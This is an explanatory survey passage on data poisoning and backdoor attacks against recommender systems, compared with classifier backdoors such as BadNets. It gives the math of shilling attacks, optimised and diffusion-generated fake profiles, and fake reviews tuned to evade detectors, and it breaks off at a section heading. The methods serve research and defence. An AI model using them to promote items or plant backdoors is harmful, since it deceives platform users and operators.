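# Backdoor and poisoning attacks on recommender systems, compared with backdoors in classifiers

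## How recommenders rank items and what a classifier backdoor is

A recommender system selects a few items for each user from a large catalogue, such as products, videos or news stories. It learns what to select from interaction data, which records the items each user clicked, bought, watched or rated. Because users produce this data themselves, the system is open to data poisoning, where an attacker changes a model's behaviour by adding or altering some of its training data. Anyone who can open enough accounts can get a product recommended to people who have never shown an interest in it. A backdoor is more specific than this. It is behaviour planted in a model that stays dormant until a trigger chosen by the attacker is present. Security researchers first described backdoors in image classifiers, and others later applied the term to recommenders, where it describes some attacks well but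 hardly fits others.

### From a table of interactions to a ranked list

Suppose five customers of a small shop have rated its four products out of five stars, as shown below. An empty cell means the customer never bought the product.

| | Tent | Stove | Lantern | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | | |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 4 | |
| Carla | 5 | | 2 | |
| Dev | | | | 5 |
| Elif | | 3 | | 4 |

Stars are explicit feedback, because the customer states an opinion. Most services have far more implicit feedback: clicks, purchases and viewing times, which their servers log automatically. An implicit version of the table records only whether a cell is filled, so Carla's two-star lantern counts in the lantern's favour as much as Ben's four-star one. The empty cells are harder to interpret. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) point out in *BPR* that they include both items the user dislikes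 and items the user might well buy next month. There are also many of them. In one of that paper's two datasets, 10,000 users of an online shop made 426,612 purchases across 4,000 products, which fills about 1% of the table.

Collaborative filtering is the general name for predicting a user's empty cells from the behaviour of other users, with no information about what the items are. Its simplest form measures how similar two items are by counting the people they share. If U_i is the set of users who interacted with item i, the cosine similarity of items i and j is

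sim(i, j) = |U_i ∩ U_j| / √(|U_i| · |U_j|)

Three people bought the tent and two bought the lantern. Both lantern buyers also bought the tent, so the two items' similarity is 2/√6, or 0.82. The tent and the novel have no buyers in common, so their similarity is 0. To rate an item for Ana, the recommender adds up that item's similarity to each item she already owns. The lantern gets about 1.2 and the novel about 0.4, so Ana sees the lantern first.

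This calculation depends entirely on co-occurrence, meaning that two items appear in the same users' histories. That is also a weakness, because other people's accounts can change a user's scores. One new account that bought both the tent and the novel would raise the pair's similarity from 0 to 0.29 and the novel's score for Ana from 0.41 to 0.62. Services cannot simply ignore co-occurrence, because it improves recommendations. Rendle and colleagues found that, on both of their datasets, plain cosine similarity clearly beat the best possible ranking that gives every user the same list.

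Matrix factorisation reaches the same end by a less direct route. Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, call it the most widely used of the traditional methods. The model gives every user u a short vector of numbers p_u and every item i a vector q_i of the same length, and the predicted score is their dot product:

r(u, i) = p_u · q_i

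Training sets the numbers in each vector, and nobody decides in advance what they stand for. With two numbers per vector, the first might reflect an interest in camping and the second an interest in reading. If Ana's vector were (0.9, 0.1), the lantern's (0.8, 0.2) and the novel's (0.1, 0.9), the lantern would score 0.74 for her and the novel 0.18.

How should training set the numbers? The obvious plan is to aim for 1 in every filled cell and 0 in every empty one. Rendle and colleagues saw a flaw in this: the empty cells are exactly the items that the model must rank later, and a model flexible enough to fit such data perfectly would give all of them 0. Their alternative, Bayesian Personalised Ranking (BPR), works on pairs. It takes an item i that the user has and an item j that the user lacks, and assumes only that the user prefers i to j. The shop's little table yields 18 such triples (u,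 i, j). In the form that *Debiased Explainable Pairwise Ranking from Implicit Feedback* (2021) gives, training minimises the average over all triples of

−ln σ( r(u, i) − r(u, j) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

and the original version adds a penalty that keeps the vectors from growing too large. When the two items score the same, a triple costs 0.69. When the owned item leads by 2 the cost drops to 0.13, and when it trails by 2 the cost is 2.13. Only the gap matters, so a score of 0.74 means nothing until there is another score beside it.

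Training draws triples at random and adjusts the vectors a little after each draw. The owned item's vector q_i moves in the direction of the user's vector p_u, the other item's vector q_j moves the opposite way, and p_u shifts to favour i over j. Because all users share the item's vector, a purchase that moves q_i changes the item's score for every user whose vector points in a similar direction to the buyer's. A fake profile, the invented interaction history of one account controlled by an attacker, therefore changes item scores for real users without altering their records.

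Once it has the scores, the service drops the items a user already has, sorts the rest and shows the first K of them, called the top-K list. The usual measure of such lists is the hit rate, HR@K, which researchers use in two ways. To judge the quality of a recommender, they hide one real interaction per user and count how often the hidden item appears in the top K. To judge an attack, they count how often the target item, the one the attacker wants recommended, appears there. Huang and colleagues define this second hit rate as the fraction of normal users whose top-K lists would include the target item. The attacker wants to raise the second hit rate, usually without changing the first, to avoid suspicion.

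Newer recommenders keep the top-K list and change how they compute the scores. Some pass the user and item vectors through a neural network as well as multiplying them, and three other families will matter later:

- A graph recommender treats users and items as points and draws a line between them wherever an interaction took place. It computes each point's vector partly from the vectors of its neighbours, so one purchase can affect customers several steps away.
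- A sequential recommender takes a user's history in order of time and predicts the next item. Su, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Potent but Stealthy*, trace the family from Markov chains through recurrent and convolutional networks to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.
- A generative recommender produces its recommendation token by token, much as a language model produces a sentence. Many name each item by a semantic ID, a short sequence of tokens, and recommend the item by generating that sequence.

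### A backdoor in an image classifier

A classifier has a simpler job than a recommender because it gives each input one label from a fixed list. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is the standard example of a classifier backdoor, built to show the risk of paying an outside firm to train a network. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, credits it as the first backdoor poisoning attack. In the paper's scenario, the customer accepts the trained network only if it does well on a private set of test images.

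Gu and colleagues began with handwritten digits. Their trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner of the image, and they first checked that this corner was dark in every ordinary image. They copied a random share of the training images, stamped the trigger on each copy, and gave it the label they wanted. For example, a stamped 1 could be labeled 5. They then trained a standard network on the original images and the stamped copies together. Since the original images kept their correct labels, the network learned to classify ordinary digits correctly, but it also learned that the trigger overrides everything else in the image. At test time, it classified a 1 as a 5 only when the trigger was present.

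The experiment covered all 90 combinations of true digit and false label. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honestly trained network's, and at least 99.9% of the stamped images received the attacker's label. The customer's private test would not have revealed the backdoor, because none of its images had the pixel.

A second experiment used photographs of American traffic signs, with a trigger about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored networks labelled stop signs as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time when the trigger was a yellow square, 94.2% when it was a picture of a bomb and 93.7% when it was a flower. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. But with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that a buyer who checked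 each class separately might well have questioned. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The researchers found groups of neurons in the traffic-sign networks that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. Several classifier defences, including a statistical test called spectral signatures, look for such internal traces. The backdoor also partly survived when the researchers retrained the last layers of a network trained on American signs, using clean Swedish signs. Accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, a much weaker effect than on the original task.

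The BadNets experiment carries over only partly to recommenders because its attacker runs the training. In the digit task, the attack worked when stamped images made up 10% of the training data, but in some runs Gu and colleagues had to change the step size or batch size before training would converge. Someone with a few hundred fake accounts on a shopping site can only contribute data and wait for the next training run.

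Two measures describe a backdoored classifier, and *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) still uses both in their original sense. The attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of test inputs containing the trigger that receive the attacker's label. Clean accuracy is the fraction of unmodified test inputs that receive the correct label. Both are needed to judge an attack. If the attacker's label is "speed limit", a network that gives every sign that label has an ASR of 100% but is too inaccurate to use, and a network with no backdoor can still have high clean accuracy. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) therefore counts an attack as successful only when it scores well on both.

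### Four attacks that share a vocabulary

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, divides data poisoning into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks. Work on recommenders adds another category, profile pollution, which may not change the training data at all.

**Untargeted poisoning**, which the survey calls indiscriminate, makes a model worse for everybody. In an example from NIST, researchers trained a spam filter on spam padded with long runs of words from legitimate email, and the filter began to block legitimate email. People switch off a filter that does this often enough. For recommenders, *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) calls the same aim system degradation and suggests that a rival platform is the likely attacker. One method, ClusterAttack, pushes the item vectors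 into dense clusters, so that many items get nearly the same score and their order becomes close to arbitrary. The owner can usually detect untargeted attacks because accuracy falls.

**Targeted poisoning without a trigger** changes the outcome for a few chosen cases and leaves the rest alone. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, set out to make a classifier mistake one particular photograph of a fish for a dog, or the reverse. They took a picture from the class they wanted as the answer and altered it, too slightly for a person to notice, until the network's internal representation of it lay close to that of the chosen photograph. Formally, the poison image is the x that minimises

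‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where t is the chosen photograph, b is the picture they started from, f gives the network's internal representation and β sets how closely x must resemble b. A person would still label the poison image correctly, and so the attack is called clean-label. After training on it, the network tended to put the nearby photograph in the same class. The researchers ran this 1,099 times with a different chosen photograph each time, and a single poison image succeeded every time, while overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average from 99.5%.

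That perfect score depended on an easy setting. Only the network's last layer was trained, and it had 2,048 adjustable weights for 1,801 training images, enough to fit every image exactly. When the whole network was trained, on a different dataset, the attack needed about 50 poison images and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

Most published attacks on recommenders belong in this class. An attacker injects fake profiles that link a target item to other items, and the recommender trains on them and ranks the target item higher. The older name for this is a shilling attack. Huang and colleagues state the goal as getting the target item into the top-K lists of as many normal users as possible. Those users do nothing unusual, and no trigger is needed, because the item keeps its higher rank for as long as the model is in use.

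A backdoor needs a signal in the input, called a trigger. NIST reports that researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers in face recognition. A backdoor has wider reach than the attack in *Poison Frogs!* because the same trigger works on many inputs. If the trigger is a note on a stop sign, it works on any stop sign, including those that did not exist during training. Shafahi and colleagues count it as a shortcoming of backdoors that someone has to get the trigger into the input at test time. For example, a retailer who wants a filter to reject a competitor's email cannot add a trigger to that email.

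**Profile pollution** alters a real user's history. Xing, Meng and colleagues first demonstrated it in *Take This Personally*, where they added false views to the records of YouTube accounts through a web page that sent requests in the visitor's name. They promoted videos from 100 existing channels to newly opened accounts, and in every trial the promoted videos appeared among the suggestions beside all 114 of the videos they then played. New accounts have no other history to compete with the false one, so this is close to the best case for an attacker. The recommender worked as designed, but on a false record, and other users' suggestions did not need to change.

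The literature disagrees about when profile pollution happens. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (2021) places profile pollution in the test phase and data poisoning in the training phase, as do Huang and colleagues. But Su and colleagues use "profile pollution" for an attack that swaps a few items in real users' histories and then trains the recommender on the result. It is sensible to define profile pollution by what the attacker alters, a real person's history, and to also call it data poisoning whenever the altered history enters training.

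### The strict test for a backdoor

"Backdoor" is used even more loosely. In *Poison Frogs!*, Shafahi and colleagues write that their chosen photograph gains a "backdoor" into the wrong class, although their attack has no trigger and they present that as an advantage. Under a strict test, an attack is a backdoor only if the same trained model shows the effect when the trigger is present and not when it is absent. BadNets passes because removing the note from the stop sign restores the right answer. *Poison Frogs!* fails because its attack has no trigger to remove. A trigger has to be something the attacker can add to an input or leave out. If the chosen photograph counted as its own trigger, every targeted attack would be a backdoor, and the term would no longer pick out a distinct kind of attack.

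The same test applies to recommenders with little change. *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* (2025) defines a backdoored model as one that gives the target item as high a score as possible for the target user when the graph of users and items contains the trigger, and scores items as usual otherwise. The paper gives fake users and false interactions as examples of triggers. A fake user can count as a trigger only if the attacker can add or remove it after training, and the target item's score rises and falls accordingly. If the fake user's history stays in the training data permanently, there is no trigger-free case to compare with, and the attack simply promotes the item.

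Checking the second half of the test is also harder in a recommender. An image classifier gives each image one label, so a backdoor that also changes the labels of untriggered images lowers clean accuracy. But a recommender that lists ten items could put the target item tenth for every user, below the items they wanted, and the hit rate for true next items would hardly change. Evidence for a backdoor in a recommender therefore has to include the target item's hit rate among users without the trigger, compared with its hit rate in a model trained on clean data.

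## Promoting an item with fake users

The most common attack on a recommender is targeted poisoning with fake profiles, which needs no trigger. *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (2024), a survey, describes a version that needs no technical skill, in which a company pays people a small fee for each false rating. Researchers mostly assume that software writes the profiles, and they study which items to include besides the target. Those other items largely determine which real users will see the target item.

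### What a fake profile contains

In *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*, Aiolli, Conti and colleagues divide the catalogue into four sets according to how a fake account uses each item. The account gives the target item the highest possible rating, or the lowest if the attacker wants to demote it. It rates the selected items because linking them to the target item helps the attack. It rates the filler items to look like an ordinary customer's account and to have something in common with real users. It leaves all other items unrated.

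Experiments usually set the poisoning ratio, here the share of accounts that are fake, between 1% and 15%, but Aiolli and colleagues think a realistic figure for a large modern service is far below 1%.

The oldest attacks use rules of thumb to fill the sets. In *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Mobasher, Burke and colleagues compare these attacks by how much the attacker must find out beforehand.

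| Attack | Selected items | Filler items | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Ratings scattered around the average of all ratings | That one average, and roughly how far ratings spread |
| Average | None | Ratings scattered around each item's own average | The average rating of every filler item |
| Bandwagon | A few best-sellers, with top ratings | As in the random attack | Which products are popular |
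| Segment | A few items that one group of customers likes, with top ratings | The lowest possible rating | What that group likes |
| Sampling | Copied from a real user, with the target item added | Copied from the same user | Complete histories of real users |

Most of this knowledge is easy to get. An outsider can estimate the overall average rating by browsing the site, many services show each item's average, and best-seller lists are public. The segment attack needs only some sense of the market. Mobasher and colleagues give the example of a children's fantasy author, who would much rather reach Harry Potter fans than readers of gardening books. They developed the segment attack from an earlier one that builds profiles from one person's known favourites, which works well but is impractical because the attacker has to start again for every victim.

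### What Lam and Riedl found

The shop example in the previous section used an item-based recommender, which compares items by the people they share. A user-based recommender instead predicts what Alice will think of a book by finding the users whose past ratings agree best with hers and combining their ratings of that book. Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues describe an attack on this method in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*. The real user closest to Alice has a correlation of 0.94 with her and gave the book 2 out of 5, so the system predicts a 2. The attacker then adds an account that correlates perfectly with Alice and gives the book a 5, and the prediction becomes 5.

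The item-based version is harder to attack. An attacker can write a fake user's whole history, but can only add entries to an item's record, which real customers have partly written already.

Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, measured how much this difference matters. They used about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site that their research group runs. To these they added 25, 50 or 100 fake users, at most about 1.3% of the total. Each fake user gave the top rating to 22 target films and rated every other film in the catalogue according to either the random or the average attack. Lam and Riedl then counted how many of the 22 appeared in each user's first 40 recommendations, because half of all recommendation searches on MovieLens ended within the first 40 films. The table gives the results for 100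 fake users. Its last column is calculated from the percentage changes in the paper.

| Recommender | Attack | Rise in predicted rating (stars) | Target films in the first 40, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Random | 0.83 | 0.57 | 10.0 |
| User-based | Average | 1.30 | 0.57 | 11.5 |
| Item-based | Random | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.8 |
| Item-based | Average | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

Target films took up more than a quarter of the list with the user-based recommender, but the item-based recommender listed fewer than one per user on average. Against the item-based recommender, the average attack moved predicted ratings much further than the random attack but put fewer target films in users' lists. A higher predicted rating is of little use to an attacker if the film still ranks 500th, so later work mostly reports hit rates.

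When Lam and Riedl added 100 random profiles that gave the target films the lowest rating, to make them appear less often, the item-based recommender showed those films 333% more often. They were not sure why. They also tested whether the user-based method was vulnerable because it consulted only 20 neighbours per prediction, and ruled this out when the method proved slightly easier to attack with 500.

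None of the attacks raised the recommender's average prediction error by more than 0.023 stars, so an operator watching only that number could easily miss them. However, an account that has rated all 3,404 films is conspicuous, as the paper points out, so a real attacker would have to use much shorter profiles.

### An attack aimed at item similarity

Lam and Riedl advised operators to prefer item-based recommenders. A year later, *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, by Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, described an attack designed for them. Their small example had eight real users and six books. They added five fake profiles that gave Alice's favourite books the same high rating as the target book and varied the ratings of the books she disliked. The similarity between the target book and her favourite book rose from −0.78 to 0.77.

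The segment attack applies this idea to a group of customers, and the similarity formula explains why it gives filler items low ratings. The item-based recommender in these experiments subtracts each user's average rating before comparing items, to correct for people who rate everything generously. Suppose a fake user gives 5 stars to the target and to five horror films, and 1 star to 24 other films. The account's average is 1.8, so the target and the horror films are all 3.2 above average, which raises their computed similarity. If the account had given 5 stars to everything, every difference would be zero and the profile would not affect the similarity. In an average attack, the filler ratings fall above and below the account's average more or less at random, so the target doesn't become consistently similar to any other film.

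Mobasher and colleagues tested the attack on MovieLens-100K, a public dataset of 100,000 ratings by 943 users. They targeted users who had given 4 or 5 stars to at least three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. Williams and colleagues, using the same segment, report that a 1% attack, about ten fake profiles, raised the item-based recommender's prediction for the target film by 0.6 stars among these horror fans. The average effect across all users was unremarkable. That would matter little to an attacker selling a horror film, and an operator who checks only site-wide averages would see less of the attack.

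### Why obscure items are easier to promote

With implicit data there are no star ratings to choose, and the attack comes down to co-occurrence. Suppose a popular item A has 100 buyers and an obscure item T has 4, one of whom also bought A. By the cosine formula from the previous section, their similarity is

1 / √(100 × 4) = 0.05

Now ten fake users take both items. A has 110 buyers, T has 14, and they share 11:

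11 / √(110 × 14) = 0.28

Customers who own A are now far more likely to see T. But if T had started with 100 buyers, 20 of whom had also bought A, the same ten accounts would have raised the similarity only from 0.20 to 30/110, or 0.27. The attacker would need about 40 accounts to match the obscure item's gain.

The difference comes from the share of each item's buyers who are fake. Ten fake buyers make up 71% of the obscure item's customers but only 9% of the established one's. The popularity of the partner item, A, also matters. If A had 10,000 buyers instead of 100, the ten accounts would raise the obscure item's similarity to it from 0.005 to only 0.03, because the formula divides by A's popularity as well. Linking the target to the most popular item in the catalogue is therefore not always the best use of a few accounts, at least against this kind of recommender.

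The experimental evidence for the rule is good but not uniform. In Lam and Riedl's user-based lists, a film's popularity accounted for 87% of the variation in how much the attack helped it, and obscure films gained the most. Their item-based lists showed no such relationship. Their fake users rated every film, which linked the target to the entire catalogue, whereas the ten accounts above link it to one item. The rule is still worrying in practice because every new product starts out obscure and its seller has the most to gain from early attention. Lam and Riedl began their study partly because a long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people were shilling new films on the site, but they looked hard for signs of this and found none.

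### Profiles chosen by optimisation

A rule of thumb ignores how the recommender actually learns. Later attacks search for the profiles that will do the most good once the recommender has trained on them. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, set this out as a problem with two levels. Let R be the real interaction data, F the fake data and θ the recommender's parameters. The attacker looks for

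min over F of L_attack(θ\*), where θ\* = argmin over θ of L_rec(θ; R ∪ F)

The right-hand part is ordinary training, in which the service fits its model to all its data, real and fake. The left-hand part is the attacker's goal, and L_attack gets smaller as the target item rises in real users' lists. The number of fake users and the number of items each may have are limited. The two parts depend on each other because any change to F changes the θ\* that training produces.

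Trying every possible set of fake users is infeasible. With 60 fake users, 30 items each and a catalogue of 3,706 films, the number of candidate datasets has more than 4,000 digits. Image attacks handle large searches by following a gradient, which shows how a slight change to each pixel would affect the result. Clicks cannot be changed slightly, because a fake user either clicked an item or did not. The hit rate is also hard to optimize with a gradient, because it stays constant until the target item enters a user's top ten and then jumps.

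The usual answer is to pretend that clicks can take any value between 0 and 1, optimise those values, and convert them back to real clicks at the end. A smoother measure also replaces the hit rate. Huang and colleagues use the following loss for each user u, where L_u is the user's current list, t is the target item and ŷ is the predicted score:

l_u = max( min over i in L_u of log ŷ_ui − log ŷ_ut, −κ )

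The first term is the gap between the last item on the list and the target item. The loss is positive while the target is below the list, and it falls steadily as the target rises. The constant κ sets how far past the threshold the attack keeps raising the target before moving on to users whose lists don't yet include it.

The remaining problem is that, in principle, the attacker must retrain the whole recommender to see what each change to the fake data does, and a search takes thousands of changes. Researchers have tried four ways around this.

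**Influence functions** estimate the effect of an extra record without retraining. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss over n records, adding a record z moves the trained parameters by roughly −(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z). The estimate is most accurate for small changes to a simple model. Huang and colleagues left an existing attack that uses influence functions out of their comparison because it would have required deriving the influence function for their neural recommender.

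Attackers using **unrolled gradients** treat training as one long calculation and differentiate through it. Each training step computes new parameters from the old parameters and the data, so the attacker can calculate how each fake click affects the final result. Time and memory grow with the number of steps, so attackers differentiate through fewer of them. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (2025) retrains its model after each batch of fake users and then differentiates through a single step. Freezing the model between batches gave comparable results with much less computation.

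Attacks based on **reinforcement learning** don't need gradients from the recommender. A program creates fake user histories, measures how well the target item does, and learns which choices improve the result. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites PoisonRec as an attack of this type that needs no knowledge of the recommender's design. However, it still needs feedback on how the item does. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) objects to a related method because few services would give an attacker that feedback at regular intervals.

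**Generative models** learn what real profiles look like and produce new ones that favour the target item. AUSH, an early example, trains one network to generate profiles and an opposing network to tell them from real ones. According to Qiao and colleagues, AUSH's profiles are often nearly identical to each other.

### Huang and colleagues' attack on a neural recommender

Huang and colleagues presented their 2021 paper as the first systematic study of poisoning attacks on deep-learning recommenders. The recommender they attacked combines matrix factorisation with a small neural network. They avoided solving the full two-level optimisation problem by training a surrogate model to stand in for the real recommender and gradually adjusting it toward the result they wanted.

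The attack creates fake users one at a time. It first gives the new user the target item and trains the surrogate normally, so that it predicts real preferences well. It then continues training with an added term that rewards a high rank for the target item. The surrogate now resembles the recommender after a successful attack, and the attack uses the 30 items it scores highest for the fake user as filler items. Each time the attack picks an item, it makes that item less likely to be picked for later fake users, which ties the target to a wider range of products.

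The table gives the hit rate in top-ten lists, averaged over ten target items for the first two datasets and five for the third. In each case, the attacker added fake accounts equal to 5% of the number of real users. The Music dataset has 701 listeners from Last.fm, and MovieLens-1M has 6,040 users.

| Dataset | Target items | No attack | Best earlier attack | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
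| MovieLens-100K | Random | 0.0025 | 0.0090 | 0.0151 |
| MovieLens-100K | Unpopular | 0 | 0.0033 | 0.0206 |
| Music | Random | 0.0024 | 0.0216 | 0.0243 |
| Music | Unpopular | 0.0003 | 0.0118 | 0.0161 |
| MovieLens-1M | Random | 0.0017 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
| MovieLens-1M | Unpopular | 0 | 0.0034 | 0.0060 |

The relative gains are large, especially for unpopular items, whose hit rate on Music rose more than fiftyfold, but the absolute gains are small. On MovieLens-1M, about 300 fake accounts put a random target item in the top ten recommendations of about 60 real users, up from 10. On MovieLens-100K, 47 fake accounts got an unpopular film recommended to about 19 real users. The optimised attack's advantage over simple methods also varies a lot. On Music, the random attack was the best earlier method and came within about 10% of the optimised attack for random target items.

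Huang and colleagues also tested each method without forcing it to include the target item in its fake profiles. This separates the effect of the items a method chooses from the effect of always including the target. The earlier attacks then had no measurable effect on MovieLens-100K, while theirs still raised the hit rate from 0.0025 to 0.0064.

### When the surrogate is the wrong model

Few attackers know which model a service runs, so they often have to guess which surrogate to use. The attack then depends on transfer, where profiles made for the surrogate also work on the service's model. *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) still calls the local surrogate a prevalent strategy, and uses matrix factorisation with the BPR loss as its surrogate.

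Huang and colleagues tested transfer by changing the number of layers in the target's neural network, and their hit rate on MovieLens-100K stayed close to 0.0150. But a network with another layer or two is still much the same recommender. Xie and colleagues tested a harder case with RevAdv, an earlier gradient-based attack. They made fake users for MovieLens-1M with one kind of matrix factorisation as the surrogate, then trained four recommenders on the resulting data. The target items' hit rate rose by 32% on the surrogate itself, 16% on matrix factorisation with the BPR loss, and 22% and 18% on two graph recommenders. The gain was therefore roughly a third to a half smaller when the target model differed from the surrogate.

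Their remedy adds a third level to the problem. Before each update of the fake data, the attack shifts the surrogate's parameters a short distance in whichever direction hurts the attack most, and then improves the fake data against that worse case:

min over F of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L_attack(θ\* + δ)

Profiles that still work after the shift should depend less on the details of one model. Xie and colleagues report better transfer on three datasets. The method assumes that a copy of the surrogate with slightly changed parameters resembles the other recommenders a service might use. But a graph recommender has a different structure from matrix factorisation, so no small change to the parameters of one will produce the other.

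### Fake users from a diffusion model

Qiao and colleagues' attack, called DLDA, is a recent example of the generative approach. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of system that many image generators rely on. Such a model learns by adding random noise to real examples and training a network to remove it. If z₀ is the vector of a real user, the noisy version after t steps is

z_t = √(ā_t) · z₀ + √(1 − ā_t) · ε

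where ε is random noise and ā_t shrinks towards 0 as t grows, until almost nothing of the original is left. Once the network can undo these steps, it can start from pure noise and arrive at the vector of a user who never existed.

DLDA first trains an ordinary recommender on a random quarter of the interaction data, which gives it vectors for users and items. While removing the noise, it guides each fake user with the target item's vector and the vector of a real user who chose that item. The real user's vector makes the fake user resemble someone who might want the item. An extra term in the training loss pushes fake users apart, since a tight cluster of accounts is easier for a detector to find. Finally, DLDA gives each account a random number of items, choosing those that score highest for its vector, and adds the target items.

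The researchers promoted five items at a time with fake accounts equal in number to 1% of real users. The table shows the hit rate of unpopular target items in lists of 50 recommendations for two graph recommenders, NGCF and LightGCN. The Douban dataset has 2,848 users and 39,586 items.

| Dataset | Recommender | No attack | Random attack | Best earlier attack | DLDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | NGCF | 0.0057 | 0.0180 | 0.0199 | 0.0206 |
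| MovieLens-100K | LightGCN | 0.0101 | 0.0170 | 0.0178 | 0.0220 |
| MovieLens-1M | NGCF | 0.0004 | 0.0021 | 0.0039 | 0.0083 |
| MovieLens-1M | LightGCN | 0.0002 | 0.0022 | 0.0026 | 0.0030 |
| Douban | NGCF | 0.0002 | 0.0033 | 0.0040 | 0.0080 |
| Douban | LightGCN | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.0026 | 0.0029 |

DLDA had the highest hit rate on all five recommenders and all three datasets the researchers tested, but its advantage over other attacks varied widely. On MovieLens-100K with NGCF, the two-decade-old random attack achieved over 80% of DLDA's improvement. On MovieLens-1M with the same recommender, it achieved about a fifth. DLDA had almost no advantage when the target items were popular. Its hit rate for these items on MovieLens-1M was 0.1006, compared with 0.0999 for an earlier gradient-based attack.

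Qiao and colleagues describe DLDA as needing no surrogate model, which is true in that it never simulates the retraining. Skipping that step makes it fast, taking about 15 seconds compared with 121 for one rival method. But the recommender it trains at the start serves partly as a surrogate, because it determines which items belong together. The paper gives LightGCN as an example of a recommender to use for this step, and LightGCN is also one of the recommenders under attack.

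### Accounts with attributes and written reviews

These profiles contain only items or ratings. Many services also hold other information about their users, and a recommender that uses it may give less weight to an account without it. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* therefore generates the fake user's attributes together with the ratings. The recommender it studies ends in a set of decision trees, which provide no gradient, so the surrogate replaces them with a small neural network.

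Yang and colleagues add text. Some recommenders read reviews to work out what a customer cares about, and a five-star rating with no explanation gives them little to go on. The researchers' own earlier attack wrote reviews with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and they found the results repetitive, incoherent and often factually wrong. The new attack, RAGAN, gives a more capable model some retrieved examples to imitate and then adjusts the style of what it writes. Two further models judge each batch of profiles. One is a review-based recommender that measures how far the target item rises, and the other is a detector that tries to spot the fakes. The attack minimises

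λ · L_transfer + (1 − λ) · L_detect

where λ sets how much promotion matters compared with staying hidden. A good review can also persuade the people who read it, and this benefits the attacker even if the recommender ignores the text.

### How much an attacker can find out

Yang and colleagues list 13 earlier attacks and mark ten of them as needing the complete table of users and items, which outsiders do not normally have. This overstates the requirements of the random and bandwagon attacks, which need only published averages and best-seller lists, but it is accurate for most optimised attacks. Tzeng and co-authors likewise judged earlier attacks effective on offline datasets but impractical on live social websites, and designed one that needs neither knowledge of the algorithm nor historical data in advance.

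Aiolli and colleagues tested what an outsider could learn by crawling, or automatically collecting, public pages. Each user's page lists the items that person rated, and each item's page lists the people who rated it, so a crawler can move between them. Because real sites slow crawlers with captchas and blocked addresses, the researchers stopped after 0.5% of the pages. They built fake profiles from what they had seen and used them to attack a nearest-neighbour recommender. Fake accounts were 5% of users, and each rated 5% of the items.

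The attacks worked on FilmTrust, a small dataset of about 35,000 ratings, unless the crawler had picked its pages at random. None worked on BookCrossing (1,891 users and 17,631 books), which is much sparser, as large commercial catalogues tend to be. Every attack based on crawled data also failed on the three biggest datasets, which held between 1.4 million and 100 million ratings. The item's predicted rating consistently rose by about one point where the researchers measured it, but outside FilmTrust this was usually too little to put the item in the top ten. They concluded that crawled data is not enough for a successful attack in practice, although it revealed much about which users and items are similar.

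This is the best reason to doubt that the laboratory figures would hold elsewhere, but it applies most directly to the attacks that Aiolli and colleagues tried, all of which used rules of thumb. Optimised attacks seem to be less affected by missing data. With only 30% of the ratings in MovieLens-1M, Huang and colleagues' attack had a hit rate of 0.0092, compared with 0.0099 with all of them. The hit rates of the bandwagon attack and the older optimised attack on matrix factorisation fell much more. DLDA also got its results with a quarter of the data.

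Qiao and colleagues drew their quarter at random from the whole table, so it covered all parts of the catalogue evenly. A crawler instead covers the area around its starting page in detail and may miss the rest, and 0.5% of the pages is a much tighter limit. The number of accounts is just as hard to scale up. An attack of 1% means nine fake users on MovieLens-100K, but a million on a service with 100 million customers.

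## Triggers made of items and accounts

The trigger in *BadNets* was a patch on an image. A recommender learns from a record of who interacted with what, so a trigger planted in that record has to be an item in a user's history or a user account. IndirectAD and AlignPoison use an ordinary product as the trigger, and SNT-BA uses a fake user. All three attacks are described in backdoor terms, but they differ in what the attacker must control and in who activates the trigger once the recommender is in use. Only SNT-BA has measurements that meet the strict test for a backdoor, and it also requires the most from the attacker.

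### IndirectAD: a trigger item as a bridge

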